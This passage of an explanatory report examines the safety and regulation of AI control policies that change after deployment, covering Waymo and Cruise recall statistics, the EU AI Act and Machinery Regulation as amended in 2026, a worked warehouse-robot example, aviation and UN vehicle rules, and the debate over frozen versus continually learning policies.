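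These figures are consistent with the recalls. None of the closed-lane incidents caused a crash, so crash rates do not include them, however close a car came to a worker. Waymo also launched its freeway service only in 2025, so most of the miles behind its record come from slower roads. The record is strong evidence that the cars are safer than human drivers on ordinary streets, but only weak evidence of how safe they are around freeway roadworks.

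Cruise had good averages as well. Days before the accident in San Francisco, it published a comparison in which its cars had 65% fewer collisions than human ride-hail drivers over their first million driverless miles. In its recall report, Cruise estimated that a collision with a similar risk of serious injury would have happened once every 10 million to 100 million miles without the software correction. By the 3/n rule, a company has to drive 30 million to 300 million miles to have a 95% chance of encountering such a fault at least once. Cruise had driven roughly 5 million driverless miles. At its current mileage, Waymo's fleet would encounter a fault that rare between twice a year and once every two and a half weeks.

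## What the law says about machines that change after approval

Product safety law mostly assumes that a machine stays the way its manufacturer built it. The manufacturer shows that a design meets the requirements before selling it. If the machine's control policy later changes, someone has to decide whether that evidence still applies. In the United States, carmakers certify their own vehicles, and regulators mostly act afterwards, through recalls such as Waymo's. The European Union settles more of the question of later changes in advance, through the Machinery Regulation of 2023 and the AI Act of 2024. In July 2026 it changed how the two laws apply together.

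### Planned changes and substantial ones

The AI Act sets detailed requirements for "high-risk" systems, which include AI that keeps certain machines safe. Before selling one, the provider must complete a *conformity assessment*, a documented check against those requirements. The system needs a new assessment after a *substantial modification*, which the Act defines as a change that was not foreseen or planned in the first assessment and that either affects compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters the system's intended purpose.

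Under Article 43, a change to a system that keeps learning in service does not count as substantial if the provider determined it at the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation. This resembles bounded adaptation, because the provider fixes the limits before the sale and the system may learn within them. But the Act has no rule on how wide the limits may be. For very small networks, it is possible to prove that every version within the limits is safe, as SafeAdapt does for a box of weights, but most providers will have to rely on tests.

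The line between a planned change and a substantial one is often unclear. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) gives the example of a retailer that uses AI to screen job applications. The retailer might retrain the system on the last twelve months of applications, which could slightly shift its performance across demographic groups. Or it might change only the scoring weights and the cut-off in the vendor's settings, which could alter the risk even though the code and training data stay the same. CERRE is a think tank, and its series on the subject had support from Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft.

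In both cases, the answer depends on which changes the first assessment covered. CERRE points out that providers can choose to describe future changes broadly, which should avoid later assessments, but they then need evidence for everything they describe. A company that makes an unplanned change to somebody else's system may also become its new provider and take on all of a provider's duties.

A planned update to one system can still cause problems in others that rely on it. In another of CERRE's examples, a hospital uses four AI systems from different vendors. One estimates a patient's risk before surgery. Two others use that estimate, one to advise on anaesthetic doses and one to set the alarm thresholds on the ward. The first vendor recalibrates its system under a plan it declared in advance, and the estimates become more accurate for elderly patients. But the scores no longer mean what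 they did when the vendors of the two dependent systems tested them, so the ward alarms may get worse even though nobody has changed the alarm system. Warehouse robots could have the same problem if one robot learns to brake later while the others still predict its movements from its old braking.

The Act also requires providers to address *feedback loops* in systems that keep learning, where biased outputs influence the inputs for later operation. Suppose warehouse workers step aside whenever a robot approaches. Its records show that people always get out of the way, so retraining teaches it to slow down less, and the workers learn to step aside sooner. The records don't reveal the danger until the robot meets a visitor who doesn't move. Engineers could break this loop by testing each version with dummies that stand still.

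### When a learning machine needs an outside assessor

The Machinery Regulation applies from 20 January 2027, replacing a 2006 directive, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026). It covers most machines with moving parts, including factory and warehouse robots. The text of the law, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), excludes road vehicles, military machines, aircraft equipment that aviation law already covers, and machines built for temporary research use in laboratories. The regulation therefore doesn't cover the X-62A or Waymo's cars, and it most likely doesn't cover robots that researchers build for their own laboratories.

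Manufacturers of many machines may assess their own products. But a *notified body*, an independent assessor designated by a member state, must take part in assessing products listed in Part A of the Regulation's first annex, as the EU's machinery expert group confirmed in its *Draft MEG meeting minutes* (2026). The European Parliament lists six categories in Part A. Most cover products with familiar mechanical hazards, such as vehicle lifts and cartridge-operated fixing tools. One covers safety components with "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" that use machine learning to perform safety functions. Another covers machines with such systems built in, though the outside assessment then applies only to those systems.

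The Regulation does not define "self-evolving". The ordinary meaning suggests a system that changes itself after delivery. Intertek (2025), a testing and certification company, also includes systems that learned their behaviour during training, whenever that training took place. On that reading, a network that detects people and stops a robot would need an outside assessor even if it no longer learns. Certification companies could gain work from this reading, but there is also a safety argument for it, because a network can be hard to check even if it never changes. The expert group was still drafting its official guide to the Regulation in April 2026.

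"Safety function" is a clearer term, meaning a function that carries out a protective measure against a risk and whose failure could increase that risk. A learned policy that only chooses routes does not perform a safety function if a separate scanner stops the robot when people are in its way. The Regulation therefore gives manufacturers a reason to use a design like Simplex, which separates the learned policy from a fixed safety mechanism.

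The Regulation's third annex sets its own limits for machines that learn. The manufacturer must establish the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. Neither the machine nor its operators may then change settings or rules, even during learning, in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation. A self-evolving machine must also stay within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct it at all times.

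The Regulation has its own definition of a substantial modification, which is narrower than the AI Act's:

| | AI Act | Machinery Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Who did not plan the change | The provider, in the first assessment | The manufacturer |
| What the change does | Affects compliance with the high-risk requirements, or alters the intended purpose | Creates a new hazard or increases an existing risk |
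| What else has to be true | Nothing | The machine needs new guards or protective devices that require changes to its safety control system, or extra measures for stability or strength |

The last row matters for learned policies because engineers can often fix a bad policy by reinstalling the old one, whereas a mechanical danger usually calls for a new guard. Read literally, the definition excludes an unplanned update that makes a robot more dangerous but requires no new guard or stabilising measure. The manufacturer must still meet the safety requirements, but the update would not automatically trigger a new assessment. Updates to humanoids are more likely to meet the definition, since a new gait may well require extra measures to keep the machine upright.

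### How the 2026 amendments join the two laws

A robot with a learned safety function would originally have had to satisfy both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation in full. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moves machinery to a different part of the AI Act, where only a few articles apply, including the rule for classifying a system as high-risk and a provision on real-world testing. The European Commission must write the other relevant AI requirements into the Machinery Regulation. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*, a guide on an independent website about the Act, describes the protection as moved rather than dropped.

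The amendments also delay the AI Act's high-risk duties, by 16 months for uses such as recruitment and 12 months for AI in regulated products, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* on the same website. The main dates are now:

| Date | What happens |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendments enter into force |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation starts to apply |
| 2 September 2027 | Deadline for the Commission's guidance on monitoring high-risk systems after sale |
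| 2 December 2027 | High-risk duties start for uses such as recruitment |
| 2 August 2028 | High-risk duties start for AI in regulated products; latest date for the AI requirements in the Machinery Regulation |

For up to 18 months, machines will have to meet the Machinery Regulation without its new AI requirements. EUROGIP, a French organisation that follows occupational safety in Europe, notes that the Regulation's general safety requirements apply in full during that time. Manufacturers may use technical standards written for the AI Act until equivalent ones exist for machinery. EUROGIP also cautions that the result will depend on what the Commission writes.

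The Commission must carry over the AI Act's technical requirements, including the duty on feedback loops, and its rules on quality management, record-keeping, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents. It is not required to carry over Article 43, which contains the AI Act's exemption for changes determined in advance. A manufacturer whose robot keeps learning will therefore probably have to rely on the Machinery Regulation's exemption for changes the manufacturer foresaw or planned. The two exemptions lead to similar results for a well-documented update, but the Machinery Regulation's definition does not tie the plan to the first conformity assessment.

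### A warehouse robot that retrains every night

Suppose a manufacturer sells a wheeled robot that retrains each night on the day's trips. In the documentation, the manufacturer declares that an update may change the robot's routes, timing and speed, up to a limit of 2 m/s, and that each new version must pass an admission test before morning. A separate laser scanner, which doesn't learn, applies the brakes when anything comes within 0.8 m of the front. The robot needs 0.7 m to stop from 2 m/s if it has the same brakes and delay as the earlier robot.

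The manufacturer has planned the updates that stay within these limits, so they are not substantial modifications under either definition. The scanner performs the safety function without machine learning, so the learned policy does not by itself require assessment by a notified body.

The manufacturer still has to consider whether the policy is a "safety component" under the amended AI Act. The amendments exclude AI used solely for non-safety purposes such as optimising performance, but they include any AI whose failure would endanger health and safety. If the scanner always stops the robot in time when the policy fails, the manufacturer can argue that the failure endangers nobody. That argument depends on what the scanner covers. If it scans a plane near the floor, it won't detect a ladder's upper rungs or the arm of someone leaning over a shelf, and a bad policy could drive a tall load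 into either.

Suppose a fault in the training software lets an update raise the speed to 3 m/s. The robot now needs 1.4 m to stop, so it reaches an obstacle detected at 0.8 m while still moving at about 2.2 m/s. The change is unplanned and increases the risk. If the manufacturer keeps the higher speed and adds a second, longer-range scanner to the safety control system, it has made a substantial modification. If it restores the 2 m/s limit in software, the robot needs no new protective device, so the change does not meet that definition. The legal result depends on the remedy, even though workers faced the same danger before either one. A fixed speed limiter outside the learned policy would have prevented that danger.

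The manufacturer has more obligations if it replaces the scanner with a camera network trained to detect people. That network performs a safety function through machine learning and keeps changing, so a notified body must assess it. The manufacturer would have to show that no nightly update within the declared limits makes the network fail to detect a person. It could not prove this for camera images, so it would have to rely on tests. Freezing the camera network and retraining only the route planner would be much easier to justify.

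Nightly updates also require a very reliable admission test. If there is a 1 in 1,000 chance each night that a dangerous version passes, and the nights are independent, the chance that at least one passes in a year is about 31%. To keep the yearly chance below 5%, the nightly chance must be no more than about 1 in 7,000. Neither EU law sets a limit on this chance, so an assessor who accepts the declared limits should also ask how many updates the manufacturer expects to make.

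### Aircraft: learned systems only, for now

The same nightly routine would be much harder to get approved on an aircraft. Under the FAA's distinction between learned and learning AI, each night's policy would be a new learned system, so the manufacturer would have to complete 365 rounds of safety assurance a year. Adaptation in flight, as on NASA's F-15, would count as learning AI, which the agency still leaves to research.

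Similarly, the 2024 machine-learning guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) covers models that engineers train and freeze before approval, and excludes learning in operation. SAE International and EUROCAE also drafted their joint standard, ARP6983/ED-324, for models trained offline. None of this forbids research flights with adaptive controllers, but a manufacturer that wants to sell such a controller has no established way to show that it is safe.

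The AI Act leaves aviation with its own approval system. The 2026 amendments add a paragraph to seven articles of the EU's aviation regulation, requiring anyone who writes detailed rules for AI safety components to take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. The EU calls this addition a technical correction. The high-risk requirements include the duty on feedback loops, which has little effect while aviation authorities accept only models that do not change after approval.

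### Road vehicles: every version on the record

Countries that approve car models before sale, including EU members and Japan, use rules negotiated at the United Nations. UN Regulation No. 156 requires a carmaker to have an audited process for managing software updates and to be able to identify which software version each car has. Before releasing an update, the carmaker must assess whether it affects any function that the authorities approved. If it does, the carmaker must go back to the approval authority, which may extend the approval or require a new one.

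The regulation also requires that if an update fails or is interrupted, the car must be able to return to its previous software or go to a safe state. This fail-safe rule protects against a faulty installation, but not against a bad policy that installs correctly, as with the Waymo release that led cars to pass stopped school buses. To catch a bad policy, the carmaker depends on its assessment before the update and on noticing the problem afterwards.

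These rules allow nightly retraining in theory, if the carmaker assesses and records every version. But if the retrained policy steers the car, most updates would affect an approved function, and an authority could hardly examine a new update every day.

A separate rule, UN Regulation No. 157, covers cars that keep their lane by themselves under limited conditions. UN negotiators have also drafted a general regulation for automated driving systems, which would require a documented safety case, an audit of the manufacturer's safety management and monitoring of cars in service. They planned to vote on it in June 2026. UN vehicle regulations enter into force at least six months after adoption, so no car could receive approval under this one before 2027.

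### Should a deployed policy keep learning?

Aviation and road vehicle rules favour frozen models because engineers can test exactly what will run. There is also good evidence that learning can undo safe behaviour, although most of it comes from simulations such as the frozen-lake experiment.

Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026), in *Position*, argue that freezing a policy is also risky, because a frozen policy gets worse as the world changes, until someone retrains it. After deployment, the machine's own actions alter the world, conditions drift, people want new things from the machine, and situations arise that training never included. The argument applies only to systems that still receive a trustworthy reward signal in service and cannot reach a perfect policy. It therefore excludes a program that has solved checkers, which has nothing left to learn.

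Behdin and colleagues simulated a pendulum that a motor has to swing upright and hold there. Friction in the joint grows roughly with the square of time, as if it were rusting, so the motor needs more and more torque. One policy learned throughout a run of 250,000 steps. The researchers saved a copy of it every 30,000 steps and ran the copies without further learning. On a pendulum without rust, the frozen copies did as well as the learner once it had settled on a good policy. On the rusting pendulum they fell behind, because a copy trained at low friction had not learned the larger torques. The same trend appeared in 30 runs.

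This is good evidence that a frozen policy can lose performance as a machine wears, but it doesn't show that continued learning is safer. The pendulum had no forbidden states, so there were no violations to count. The experiment also didn't include a frozen policy trained in advance on a range of friction levels, which might have coped much better. Behdin and colleagues acknowledge that tuning the learning rate might narrow the gap.

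The two commercial examples are more impressive but concern software. Cursor Tab, which suggests code to programmers, handles over 400 million requests a day and goes from one version to the next in about two hours. After learning from users' reactions, it made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them 28% more often. Lyft's system for matching drivers with passengers learns during operation and brings in over $30 million in extra revenue a year. A bad code suggestion wastes a moment of a programmer's time, and a bad match delays a passenger by a few minutes, so these examples are of little use in judging a machine that can run someone over.

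A robot may also lack the trustworthy reward that the argument requires. Cursor gets feedback within seconds, when a programmer accepts or rejects its suggestion. A warehouse robot can measure how long a delivery took, but it may have no record of passing 5 cm behind a worker who never noticed it. Behdin and colleagues concede that feedback from a home robot is sporadic and that a worn sensor can corrupt the signal. For safety, they recommend continuous monitoring and a fallback policy. Their best example, Lyft, had an admission test, since they report that it ran extensive trials before its worldwide launch.

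One of their recommendations, that engineers treat saved models as "evolving rather than versioned artifacts", conflicts directly with current law. UN rules require carmakers to know which version each car has, and American recalls define a defect by the releases that contain it. Without versions, accident investigators could not be sure which policy had controlled the machine, and a manufacturer could not tell which machines had the same fault. A machine that keeps learning would at least have to store its parameters often enough for engineers to reconstruct the policy in use at the time of an accident.

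Behdin and colleagues also count periodic retraining as a form of continual learning, but object mainly that people, rather than the system, decide when to retrain. The two sides therefore disagree less than they first appear to, and the practical question is how fast the world changes compared with how fast engineers can assess a new version. If a robot's joints wear out over months, a new frozen model every few weeks should keep up. If an aircraft loses part of a control surface, no admission test is fast enough, and the choice is between a frozen controller designed to tolerate the damage and one that adapts within fixed limits.

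Wear can also make the safety mechanism itself out of date. If the warehouse robot's brakes lose half their force, stopping from 2 m/s takes 1.2 m, and the scanner's 0.8 m is too short. A policy that keeps learning might slow down earlier, which would hide the fault on most trips. But at full speed the robot would still hit anyone who stepped out 0.8 m in front of it. The manufacturer therefore has to keep measuring the brakes whether or not the policy is frozen.
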